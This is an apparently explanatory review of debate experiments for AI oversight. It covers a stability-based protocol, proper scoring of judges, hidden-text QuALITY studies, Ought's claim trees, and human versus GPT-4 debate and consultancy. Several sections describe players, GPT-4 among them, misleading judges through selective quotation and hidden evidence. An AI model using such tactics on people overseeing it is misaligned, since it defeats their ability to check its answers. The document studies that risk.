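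An honest prover that knows all ten sub-claims are true can say that 90% is too low and collect a reward. The possible rewards grow each round, so an estimator that keeps giving poor estimates eventually loses more than it gained.

This works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the sub-claims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument with twenty steps that fails if any step is false has a ρ of 20, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 20% doubt about the conclusion.

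The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels below the original claim. With three levels, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but only 1/160,000 if ρ is 20. The estimator has to keep its errors well below this margin, which takes more computation as the margin shrinks. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* sub-claims per round. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so each round can have only a few sub-claims.

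The result also assumes that the honest prover can answer every sub-question that comes up, that the person at the end judges the small claims correctly, and that the estimator can adapt to a prover whose strategy is already fixed. The protocol rejects a true answer if no stable argument for it exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the estimator can still defeat false arguments, stable or not. Their original theorem contained an error. The July 2026 revision fixes it by defining stability with the probability of each sub-claim on its own instead of the conditional probabilities used in the first version.

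In many cases it is reasonable to require that a reading of a text be stable. A reading is stable if many passages support it, or if it rests on a single clear line, since the conclusion is then no more doubtful than the line. The solution to a detective story may be unstable if it needs twenty deductions in a row. The assumption about the final judgement is more troublesome, because people may disagree about a small interpretive claim as much as about a large one. The theorem cannot show how often real arguments meet its conditions.

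### Which answer is right, or who argued better

Judges can be told to decide which answer is right or which player argued better. The 2018 instruction to choose whoever said the most useful true thing combines the two. Michael and colleagues asked judges only which answer was right. Barnes and colleagues asked them whether a claim was more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Barnes and Christiano later had judges compare answers instead of calling claims true or false, because some statements, such as "The King of France is bald", are hard to classify either way.

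Barnes and colleagues also told their judges that exactly one player was trying to be helpful and truthful. A judge who believes this can rule against a player who is proven to have lied and accept anything both players agree on, which is much easier than weighing two whole cases against each other.

Without that assumption, catching one player in a lie does not necessarily show that the other is right. Suppose one player denies that Marta is deceiving her mother and says that the postman handed her a letter, and the opponent proves that he didn't. The mother may still know the old letter by heart and so not be deceived. The player would then have lied in defence of the correct answer.

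How much a caught lie should count against a player depends on how often players on each side are caught lying. Suppose the judge starts at 50–50, and that players with the wrong answer are caught in a lie in 40% of debates and players with the right answer in 20%. When the judge catches one player, the probability that the other is right is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67%. If both sides are caught equally often, it stays at 50%. It reaches 100% only if players with the right answer are never caught lying.

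A judge who reasons like this gives a fair verdict but may be bad at teaching players to argue honestly, because a player who exposes a lie on a side issue gets little credit and the liar loses little. School debates often count an unanswered claim as established, but that favours whoever speaks last. Another option is to make the first player caught in a falsehood lose, but then players do best to say as little as possible. For example, if the judge can add only two numbers at a time and must decide the total of a long list, a player who just states a total gives the opponent nothing the judge can check, while a player who shows the partial sums risks being caught in a mistake.

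Barnes and colleagues tried to solve this by telling judges that any claim a player didn't challenge would probably have survived a challenge. They doubted this, since a losing player has a reason to raise even weak objections. They also worried that judges who reward only perfect honesty would give a mostly honest player no reason to improve.

Michael and colleagues did not tell their judges to punish lies heavily, because players with the right answer can misread a story. Judges still usually ruled strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. In at least one debate, the player with the right answer had lied on purpose.

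### Scoring the judge's confidence

Asking for probabilities lets a judge admit that a debate has not settled the question. To encourage judges to report what they really believe, Michael and colleagues ranked them by the average of this score:

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the answer in the key, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. The best possible score is 0. A judge who gives the right answer 80% scores log₂(0.8), or −0.32, before the deduction for length. If the judge gives 80% to the wrong answer, the right one has 20%, and the score is log₂(0.2), or −2.32. Continuing the debate twice lowers these scores to −0.42 and −2.42.

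The next table leaves out the deduction and shows why exaggerating doesn't help. The last column gives the average score of a judge who is right 80% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average if right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 60% | −0.74 | −1.32 | −0.85 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −0.92 |

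A judge who is 80% confident gets the best average score by reporting 80%. The same holds for any level of confidence, so the score is a strictly proper scoring rule. A judge at 90% should continue if another round would raise that to 92%, because the expected score would improve by about 0.07, which is more than the 0.05 deduction.

Barnes and Christiano needed a similar rule for probabilities that the players state. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest player says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the player whose number is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest player wins 98% of the time. With logarithmic scores, the honest player averages about −0.14 and the dishonest one about −0.27, because the dishonest player scores far lower when the claim is false.

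Michael and colleagues scored each player by the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that player's answer. They did not deduct points for length, because a deduction would have given a player who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly. This scoring is not quite zero-sum. If the judge ends at 50%, both players score −1. If the judge ends at 90% for one player, that player scores −0.15 and the other scores −3.32. A player who thinks both sides are equally likely to get the 90% therefore expects an average of −1.74 from such a verdict, and would do better to leave the judge at 50%.

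## What the judge is shown of the text

A judge who has not read the text learns about it only from the players, within limits that the experimenters set.

### Why experimenters hide the text

A judge who can read the text has less reason to listen to the players. In earlier experiments on QuALITY questions, judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, and debate did not significantly improve their accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that these judges learned more from skimming than from the players' excerpts, and so mostly ignored the players. They gave their own judges unlimited time with the arguments but no access to the story.

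Hiding a story only works if the judge doesn't already know it. Michael and colleagues let each participant judge just one question per story. Before 91% of the debates, the judge put the chance of each answer between 45% and 55%, so judges could infer little about the answer from the question alone.

It is harder to hide the text from language models, because their training data probably includes the stories on Project Gutenberg. But in the no-help baseline of Khan and colleagues, language-model judges chose correctly only 48% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, so they don't seem to have remembered the stories.

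### How software checks quotations

In Khan and colleagues' system, a player puts each quotation between tags. The software removes punctuation and capital letters from both the quotation and the story, then searches the story for that exact run of words. It labels the quotation verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't. It does not check lines that a player copies without tags. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations, but language-model judges sometimes believed the others.

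This check stops a player from changing a word or joining two distant phrases into one quotation, but a player can still cut a sentence short, as one did with the postman in the Marta debate. Because the software ignores punctuation, a player in that debate could also quote "He has found work at the harbour" without its speech marks. The judge might then think the narrator is saying this, when Marta is reading it aloud.

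Michael and colleagues highlighted verified quotations in yellow. A side panel listed them in the order they appear in the story, so the judge could see which events came first.

Their limit on quotations kept the judge from seeing most of the story. In an average debate between people, the judge saw 3.5% of it, or about 970 characters. Advisers in consultancies revealed an average of 5.8%. Khan and colleagues instead limited the whole transcript, including both arguments and quotations, to 900 words.

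Khan and colleagues ran debates in three versions to find out how much the quotations mattered, with GPT-4-Turbo as both players and the judge. The judge was most accurate when players could only quote, less accurate when they could both quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Allowing players to use their own words helped the player with the wrong answer, but Khan and colleagues kept the combined version because it was more natural to read. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a questionnaire, 81% said they mostly used quotations to decide.

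### What a player can do with genuine quotations

A player who cannot invent lines can still choose which ones to show the judge. Michael and colleagues give an example from the story "The Cool War", in which a Russian spy named Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents. The question is why. According to the answer key, he wants to use the agents as scapegoats for his own plans. The rival answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

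The best evidence for the wrong answer is Pashkov's remark to the Cubans: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." Software can confirm that the quotation is genuine, but not that Pashkov meant it, since he is a spy talking to people he is about to frame. When GPT-4 played both sides, each player quoted this line in support of its own answer.

In a debate between people, one player opened by quoting the remark, and the judge then gave the wrong answer a 70% chance. The opponent later quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car, and pointed out that this happens after the sale. The judge ended the debate 99% sure of the right answer.

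In a consultancy on the same question, the adviser had to defend the wrong answer and used the same remark. The adviser quoted the passage where Pashkov pockets the invoice, but not the one where he plants it. The judge asked for evidence for the other answer and learned that the Cubans were arrested, but not that Pashkov had framed them. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and noted that the adviser might be hiding something. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

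Judges can counter selective quotation by asking for more of the text. Participants in Michael and colleagues' study recommended asking an adviser to extend particular quotations, or to quote from parts of the story that had not come up. In the debate about Pashkov, the judge kept asking the player with the wrong answer for the whole conversation with the Cubans. The conversation exceeded the quotation limit, but the part the player quoted included Pashkov pocketing the invoice, which helped the other side.

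### Missing the text and missing the point

The main objection to hiding the text is still that a judge who has not read it differs from one who has read it and missed the point. Carro and colleagues relay the criticism that secret access and verified quotations limit how fully an experiment can test the advantages theory predicts for debate. Kenton and colleagues also ran tasks in which the judge sees everything the players see and is weaker only at reasoning.

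Verified quotations make the difference larger, because software can check whether a line is in the story, but no comparable tool can check whether an inference from it is sound. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where players can give the judge verified evidence. Without such evidence, a player with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was correct.

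Part of Khan and colleagues' reply to the objection is practical: they had tried the alternatives, which did not work. When GPT-4 players debated questions from general-knowledge tests such as MMLU before a weaker model, Claude 2, the judge did no better than it did alone. The researchers guessed that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments. When GPT-4 filled all three roles, debate beat ordinary prompting on only one of ten question sets. Hiding the text forced the judge to depend on the players and also let the researchers use their strongest model as the judge.

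Michael and colleagues add that a supervisor of a very capable system would lack much of what the system knows. A story too long to quote in full resembles, on a small scale, a scientific literature too large for the supervisor to read.

This reply justifies starting with hidden text, but it does not show that the results also hold when the gap is one of skill. Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, agreed with a critic that hidden-passage debates are a narrow test and said other subjects were needed. The practical argument also depended on the models of the time. Carro and colleagues later ran debates without a hidden text and created the gap by choosing judges who were not experts or who scored lower on standard tests. They call this substitute imperfect too.

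### Ought's experiment with film reviews

In 2020, the research organisation Ought tested whether people could judge a claim about a text if each of them saw only a small piece of the argument. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read the whole of a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false.

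The same expert then built the case for the claim, even if it was false, by writing sub-claims and finding quotations to support each one. A second expert added quotations intended to undermine each step. Ought called the result a claim tree and prepared every tree at three depths:

- At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the root claim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttal.
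- At depth 2, some judges saw the root claim with its sub-claims and estimated how likely it was if all the sub-claims were true. Others saw one sub-claim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely that sub-claim was.

At least four people judged each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates and counted the step as valid if that figure was above a chosen threshold. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails if the threshold is 50%. A tree passed only if every step in it passed.

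In an ordinary debate, one judge reads the whole transcript, and a strong argument can make up for a weak one. Ought's judges never saw the whole argument, and one failed step was enough to reject the claim. This rule is a problem for claims with several independent supports, which should survive the loss of one. Small errors also add up. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, independently, a tree of four sound steps passes only 66% of the time. The players also could not answer each other or the judge. People judged every step in Ought's method, whereas the recursive debates at OpenAI followed one disputed point at a time.

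#### The results

Ought made 51 trees and limited its main analysis to the 49 that had enough judgments for every step. The root claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. The judges gave 2,722 estimates, including 1,552 for the 207 steps at depth 2.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
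| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to all 51 trees, so the columns do not cover exactly the same claims. The scores of 33 correct out of 51 and 34 out of 49 are too close to show that sub-claims helped, and Ought does not claim that they did.

The accuracies are also inflated, because Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data. For each depth, it chose the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. At depth 2, this meant taking roughly the lowest estimate for each step and requiring it to exceed 23%. At depth 0, where judges had no evidence, rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51, and the fitted settings raised this to 0.55. When judges just guessed whether each root claim was true, they were right about only 20 of the 51.

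Other settings gave much worse results. Accuracy at depth 2 fell to 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and to 0.55 with the median and a threshold of 75%. The settings mattered so much because judges looking at the same step often disagreed widely, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims.

There was still some sign that the method could find bad arguments. Ought measured the weakest step in each depth-2 tree using the 25th percentile of the estimates. That figure was below 25% in nine trees with false root claims, but in only one with a true root claim.

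The experiment had other weaknesses. The experts chose claims that suited depth-2 trees, and many participants judged more than one step of the same tree, although Ought excluded judgments from people who said this had influenced them. The accuracies are best read as a rough first result. The mistakes are more informative, because Ought went back to the reviews to find out what had caused them.

### Where quotations fell short

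For this analysis, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Some of the causes had little to do with quotation. For instance, mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12 wrong rejections. But three problems would also affect a debate in which the judge relies on short excerpts.

#### Irony and figurative language

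One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer was calling immature people in their twenties "kids" and "brats", but a judge who sees only these lines could reasonably conclude that the activists are teenagers.

Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the activists are older, because several remarks suggest it. For example, one of them is a college graduate. But quoting that fact shows only that one member of the group has left high school, and the other hints are just as weak on their own. The second expert could not find a short quotation that corrected the false impression.

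Ought describes the general problem with probabilities. Let *S* be the false claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text. Then

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

The claim is more likely than not given the quotation alone, but very unlikely given the full text. In some reviews, a passage of about 300 characters would have corrected the judge, but the limit was 200. In others, the necessary context was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, so a slightly higher limit would not have helped.

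#### Evidence spread over many paragraphs

The same problem can affect true claims. In one review, a long paragraph describes the troubles of a woman named Ruth. She deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic behind a smoking pickup truck, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. Ought's researchers judged the paragraph as a whole to be positive about the film, but no single sentence in it conveys much about the film's quality. Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to six of the 12 wrong rejections.

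Khan and colleagues had similar difficulties with stories. In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Michael and colleagues raise a broader worry, that people may be unable to briefly justify some of what they have learned from many examples. A reader's sense of a critic's tone may be like this, since a reader can correctly judge that a review is affectionate without being able to name the words that show it.

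Ought suggested larger trees as a remedy but did not test them. A player in an ordinary debate can describe the paragraph about Ruth in their own words. The judge cannot check the description, but the opponent can challenge it.

#### Missing evidence

Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. In the review, the film's artistic treatment of history was what excited the reviewer. The sub-claims covered the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism, its controversial reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. None of them establishes that the politics caused this excitement, though together they sound convincing.

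The second expert needed to point out that the review never connects the excitement with the politics, but could only quote from the text, and no quotation can show that something is absent. Judges overlooked missing evidence for eight of the nine false claims that the method accepted. Ought proposed letting people write rebuttals in their own words but had not tried it.

Ordinary debates already let a player claim that the text contains no such line, and the opponent can disprove this by quoting one. If the opponent quotes nothing, the judge has some reason to think that the line is missing, as long as the opponent is competent and had enough space to quote it. Khan and colleagues told players to point out when an opponent's argument lacked quotations. A consultancy has no opponent, so the judge has no such test. Khan and colleagues found that judges could not tell whether an adviser had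 shown no contrary evidence because there was none or because the adviser was hiding it.

### How much missing context can matter

A genuine quotation can mislead a judge who reasons correctly, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. The calculation uses odds, the probability that a reading is right divided by the probability that it is wrong.

The judge starts with a 50% probability that the reading is right, or odds of 1 to 1. One player quotes a passage that is three times as likely to appear in the text if the reading is right as if it is wrong, which raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. The opponent then shows the surrounding context, which multiplies the odds by 1/12 and lowers them to 1 to 4, or 20%.

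If the context is too long to quote, the judge stays at 75% and rules for a reading that a person with the full text would give only a 20% chance, even though the judge has weighed the available evidence correctly. The missing context would have multiplied the odds of that reading by 1/12. The shift is larger in the cases that Ought describes, where the odds fall from more than 1.5 to less than 1/9, a factor of less than 1/13.5.

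Context scattered through the text can help even if the opponent shows only some of it. Suppose the context consists of five remarks that count independently, each multiplying the odds by about 0.61. All five together give the factor of 1/12.

| Remarks the opponent can quote | Probability of the reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 29% |
| 5 | 20% |

The opponent still loses narrowly when the quotation limit allows two remarks and wins when it allows three, although the judge then remains much less certain than someone who has read everything. Such a limit can therefore decide who wins, and it favours a reading based on one striking line over one based on many small hints.

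The judge can partly correct for this by remembering that a player searched the whole text for the best line. The factor of 3 would be reasonable if the judge had come across the quotation by chance. But suppose a player could find an equally good line in 90% of texts where such a reading is right and in 60% where it is wrong. Seeing such a line then multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the judge should move from 50% to 60% rather than to 75%. A good line for a bad reading is easier to find in a longer text, so a single quotation from one should count for less.

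## Debates argued by people

Three experiments on QuALITY questions used arguments that people wrote. In the first two, from 2022, the arguments did not make judges more accurate. In the third, from 2023, judges were right more often after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser.

### One argument for each answer

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read the texts and defend assigned answers. Writers had up to 500 characters for each argument and supported it with one to three quotations. They did not reply to each other's arguments. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned $0.10 if it was right and $0.50 if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

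One question was about what showed the humility of Si Pond, a space pilot. According to the answer key, it was his failure to realise that people in a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The rival answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the rival answer quoted a line about how Si would have preferred a more tangible reward, and argued that Si did not care for symbols of prestige. A judge could accept all of this and still have to decide whether someone who doesn't care for prestige is humble.

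The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They could read the question and the two answers for as long as they liked, then had 90 seconds with the whole story and another 30 seconds to choose an answer. Some also saw both writers' quotations, and others saw the quotations and the arguments. Three workers judged each question, and the published data cover 1,472 questions.

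The researchers used a wrong answer if hurried readers had often chosen it, if careful readers had found it the most tempting, or both. They reported judge accuracy separately for these groups:

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
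| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

The quotations raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding the arguments lowered it by about 2 to 5 points, although Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. The drop was largest on questions whose wrong answers had tempted only careful readers. Those questions are probably the closest to a contest between two readings, but the differences between the rows are too small to support firm conclusions.

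Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the result. Half the workers who saw the arguments answered within 57 seconds, and in pilots it made almost no difference whether the limit was 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Mistrust may have played a part, since 21 of the 91 workers who answered a survey said they ignored the arguments, some after finding them misleading. But these workers were about as accurate as the ones who used the arguments. Workers who read the quotations did better than those who didn't.

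The workers also favoured longer arguments and answers with more quotations. Each extra quotation raised the share of workers who chose an answer by about 4 percentage points. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so length did not help identify the right answer.

Parrish and colleagues suggest that the arguments failed because they were independent of each other. If the arguments in the Marta debate had been independent, the opponent could not have exposed the shortened quotation about the postman.

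### Adding a rebuttal

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by hiring new writers to rebut the existing arguments. The writers could add their own quotations.

The researchers also chose their judges more carefully, trying out 32 freelancers from 144 applicants and keeping the 16 most accurate. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could again look at the whole story. They gave one answer after the first round and another after the rebuttals. For comparison, some judgements were made with the story and quotations but no arguments.

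Judges could abstain. Under the first pay rule, they earned more by abstaining unless they were at least 60% sure. The researchers found the judges too confident and raised this to 75%. The table gives the final judgements, and its last column leaves out abstentions:

| When to answer | What the judge saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
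| At least 60% sure | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| At least 60% sure | Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| At least 75% sure | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| At least 75% sure | Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

None of the differences between judgements with and without arguments was statistically significant. Under the stricter rule, judges who saw arguments were right 60.6% of the time before the rebuttals and 64.7% afterwards. The figure for judgements without arguments also rose, from 63.3% to 66.7%, so the judges may just have benefited from a second look.

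The rebuttals were not obviously bad. The researchers read all the arguments about four stories and rated them by how close each came to the best argument the writer could have made. Arguments and rebuttals on both sides averaged more than 7 out of 10. About 90% of the rebuttals for right answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly addressed the opposing argument.

While rating them, the researchers noticed two kinds of question. With the first kind, one answer was plainly true and the other false. Writers with the true answer quoted the relevant facts, and their opponents had to mislead or lie. The second kind asked for an interpretation, such as of a story's mood. The arguments on these questions were more evenly matched, and both answers could be right, although one was better or more complete. A judge would most want help with interpretive questions, and Parrish and colleagues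 suspect that they make debate about texts especially difficult. The researchers didn't report judge accuracy separately for the two kinds, so their results don't confirm this.

### Debates between experienced debaters

Michael and colleagues followed the protocol described earlier, hiding the story from the judge and letting the judge question the players. Their 19 participants took turns as players and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. All the judges earned an hourly wage, and their scores affected only their place on a leaderboard.

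The participants learned the right answer as soon as a session ended, and they met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. Between February and August 2023, they completed 413 sessions averaging about 1,000 words. In some of these, GPT-4 replaced the human players.

| Players and format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotations per round (characters) | Average judge score | Calibration error |
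|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

#### Accuracy and confidence

With human players, debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about zero to 21 points. That calculation treats the sessions as independent, although several debates often concerned the same story and some concerned the same question. The advantage was still barely significant when the researchers allowed for differences in skill between judges, which were large. The two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them.

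Human advisers with the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time. If exactly half the advisers had the wrong answer, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% means that they sided with advisers who had the right answer about 88% of the time. Most of the judges' mistakes in consultancies therefore came from believing advisers who were misleading them.

Both methods look worse by score than by accuracy. A judge who said 50–50 and stopped at once would have scored −1, which is better than the average for consultancies and only slightly worse than the average for debates. Judges were right in most consultancies, but they lost more points to confident mistakes and deductions for length than they gained.

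Calibration error measures the gap between judges' stated confidence and their accuracy. The researchers grouped verdicts into 10-point confidence bands and averaged the gaps. The average gap was 11 points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. In debates, judges tended to be right more often than they expected when they stated less than 90% confidence, but when they stated at least 95%, they were right only 88% of the time.

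Michael and colleagues also report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies. This seems to refer to the number of rounds, which averaged 2.7 in debates and 4.0 in consultancies. The players wrote more per round in debates, and multiplying average rounds by average characters per round gives about 3,600 characters per debate and 4,000 per consultancy. Debates therefore probably saved less reading time than the 68% suggests.

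#### GPT-4 as the player

When GPT-4 was the player, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did. In debates, 35% of what it quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people. Judges gave it an average of 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with the opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people.

GPT-4 was especially poor at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. They learned to ask about the other answer or request a summary of the whole story, and the model's replies often revealed that it was defending the wrong answer. When it was defending the right answer, its replies revealed no such problem, and the judge could remain suspicious.

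Michael and colleagues infer that more skilful players make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised average accuracy from 78% to 84% in debates and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancies, but neither change was statistically significant. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 12 points larger with people than with GPT-4, with a standard error of about 8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 also differed from the human debaters in more than skill, because its makers had trained it to be helpful and honest. The trial tested only one 2023 model with one set of instructions, and later models argue much better.

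### The mistaken verdicts

The researchers recorded the causes of every wrong verdict in the human debates and consultancies. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. A wrong verdict could have several causes, and the table leaves out some less common ones.

| Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The player with the right answer failed to use important evidence | 11 | 5 |
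| The judge missed a clear argument for the right answer | 9 | 5 |
| The wrong answer fitted the judge's intuition | 7 | 6 |
| The judge stopped after one round | 6 | 2 |
| The judge misunderstood the question | 4 | 1 |
| The question rested on a false assumption, or the key was plainly wrong | 3 | 1 |
| The question turned on slight differences in meaning | 2 | 0 |
| The right answer required a large inference or a guess | 1 | 2 |
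| The judge could not get key evidence from an adviser with the wrong answer | Not applicable | 13 |

Michael and colleagues expect that as players improve, the most common problem in debates will shrink, because a better player would find the missing evidence, while the most common problem in consultancies will grow, because a better adviser would hide evidence more skilfully. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that a better player with the wrong answer would also be harder to beat. Judges could sometimes get an adviser to reveal hidden evidence. In one consultancy, a judge kept asking the adviser to fill the gaps between quotations and reached the right verdict after nine speeches, but the researchers call this outcome atypical.

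At most six of the 24 mistaken debates involved a faulty question, a slight difference in meaning or a large inference from the story. This does not show that debate works well for interpretation, because the researchers had already removed every question on which careful readers disagreed, leaving few disputed readings to test. Four of the people who classified the mistakes had also been players or judges. The categories describe what went wrong, not the type of claim being debated, so they cannot show whether judges made more mistakes about interpretations than about stated facts.

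The transcripts show that interpretive debates can be lost for other reasons. In one debate, about the story "The Avenger", the question was what the opening scene means by the end of the passage. According to the key, the narrator is at odds with himself because he is a logical being but killing a man named Peter has moved him. The rival answer was that he has completely accepted cold logic. The player with the right answer quoted a line in which a tear runs down the narrator's cheek. Although the question was about the opening scene, the judge complained that this player relied on early information. The judge ended the debate after one round, giving the wrong answer a 70% probability.

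Another debate was about the title of "Jupiter's Joke", in which a court sends a prisoner, Casey, to face supposedly deadly creatures on Jupiter. According to the answer key, the joke is that the creatures are less dangerous than people think. The rival answer was that the creatures are tricking Casey and plan to rob him and hold him for ransom. Neither player could quote anything about a joke. The player with the right answer argued that the joke was irony, a mismatch between what Casey expects and what he finds, but had wrongly said that some emeralds were on Jupiter when the story puts them on Mars. The judge gave the wrong answer a 90% probability, mainly because of what they took to be lies. The judge could check where the emeralds were, though their location had little to do with the title's meaning.

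A verdict could also match the answer key when both answers were false. One question asked for the specialties of the Red and Green Doctors in the story "Rx", which are medicine and surgery, but the judge had to choose between "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". One player first pointed out that neither was correct, then argued that the question writer must have meant "Blood, Brain". The judge chose "Unknown" with 60% confidence, and the verdict counted as correct.

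### Why the results differ

| | One-turn experiment | Two-turn experiment | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to five minutes per judgement | Only what the players quote |
| Judge can question the players | No | No | Yes |
| Players | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly university debaters |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 freelancers selected for accuracy | The same 19 people who played |
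| Main comparison | Both sides' quotations without arguments | Both sides' quotations without arguments | One adviser, with the wrong answer half the time |
| Result | Arguments did not help | Arguments and rebuttals did not help | Debate led by 10 points |

#### The comparison condition

The results may not contradict each other, because the experiments measured different things. Parrish and colleagues measured what arguments add for a judge who already has quotations from both sides. A judge in a consultancy has quotations from only one side. A debate adds the opponent's quotations and arguments, and either could have produced the 10-point lead.

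Michael and colleagues did not test quotations from both sides without arguments, so their data cannot separate the effect of the quotations from that of the arguments. The one-turn experiment suggests that the quotations could account for much of the benefit, since they helped even judges who could search the story themselves. But it had no consultancy condition, so it cannot show whether its arguments would have helped judges more than a single adviser would.

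None of the three experiments tested how judges did without help, a baseline that Kenton and colleagues later included. Michael and colleagues' judges usually began close to 50–50, so even with consultancies they probably did better than guessing.

#### Hidden text

Michael and colleagues include hidden text in their explanation. They say judges in both earlier experiments had 90 seconds with the story, but judges in the two-turn experiment had up to five minutes. The arguments weren't useful even with the extra time, though this is weak evidence about judges who cannot see the story at all.

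None of the main experiments compared hidden and visible text under otherwise equal conditions. The pilot for the two-turn experiment came close, since its judges first saw quotations, with or without arguments, and saw the story only for their last judgement. The researchers used the pilot to select judges and set the time limit. A larger experiment with the same design could show whether arguments help only while the text is hidden.

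#### Rebuttals and questions from the judge

The two-turn experiment tested one written rebuttal and found no effect when the judge could read the story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a later experiment with language models as players, also found that judges were equally accurate in one-turn and two-turn debates. An extra turn alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

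An open-ended debate may still work differently, since neither player can count on having the last word. Six of the 24 debates that ended in a wrong verdict lasted only one round, which might suggest that further rounds help. Testing this would also require knowing what share of the correct verdicts came after one round.

The judge's questions cannot fully explain debate's lead over consultancy either, since judges could question advisers too. Questions may have been more useful in debates, where an opponent could correct a misleading answer. Khan and colleagues later found that people judging claims about hidden texts did better with model-written debates than with consultancy, whether or not they could interact with the players. Debate about a hidden text can therefore beat consultancy even when the players are models and the judge asks no questions.

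#### Skill and practice

The GPT-4 trial kept the rules and the hidden text but changed the players, so it offers some evidence that skill matters, though the evidence is weak for the reasons already given. It can't show whether the debate team argued better than the freelance writers, because the two groups never argued under the same rules.
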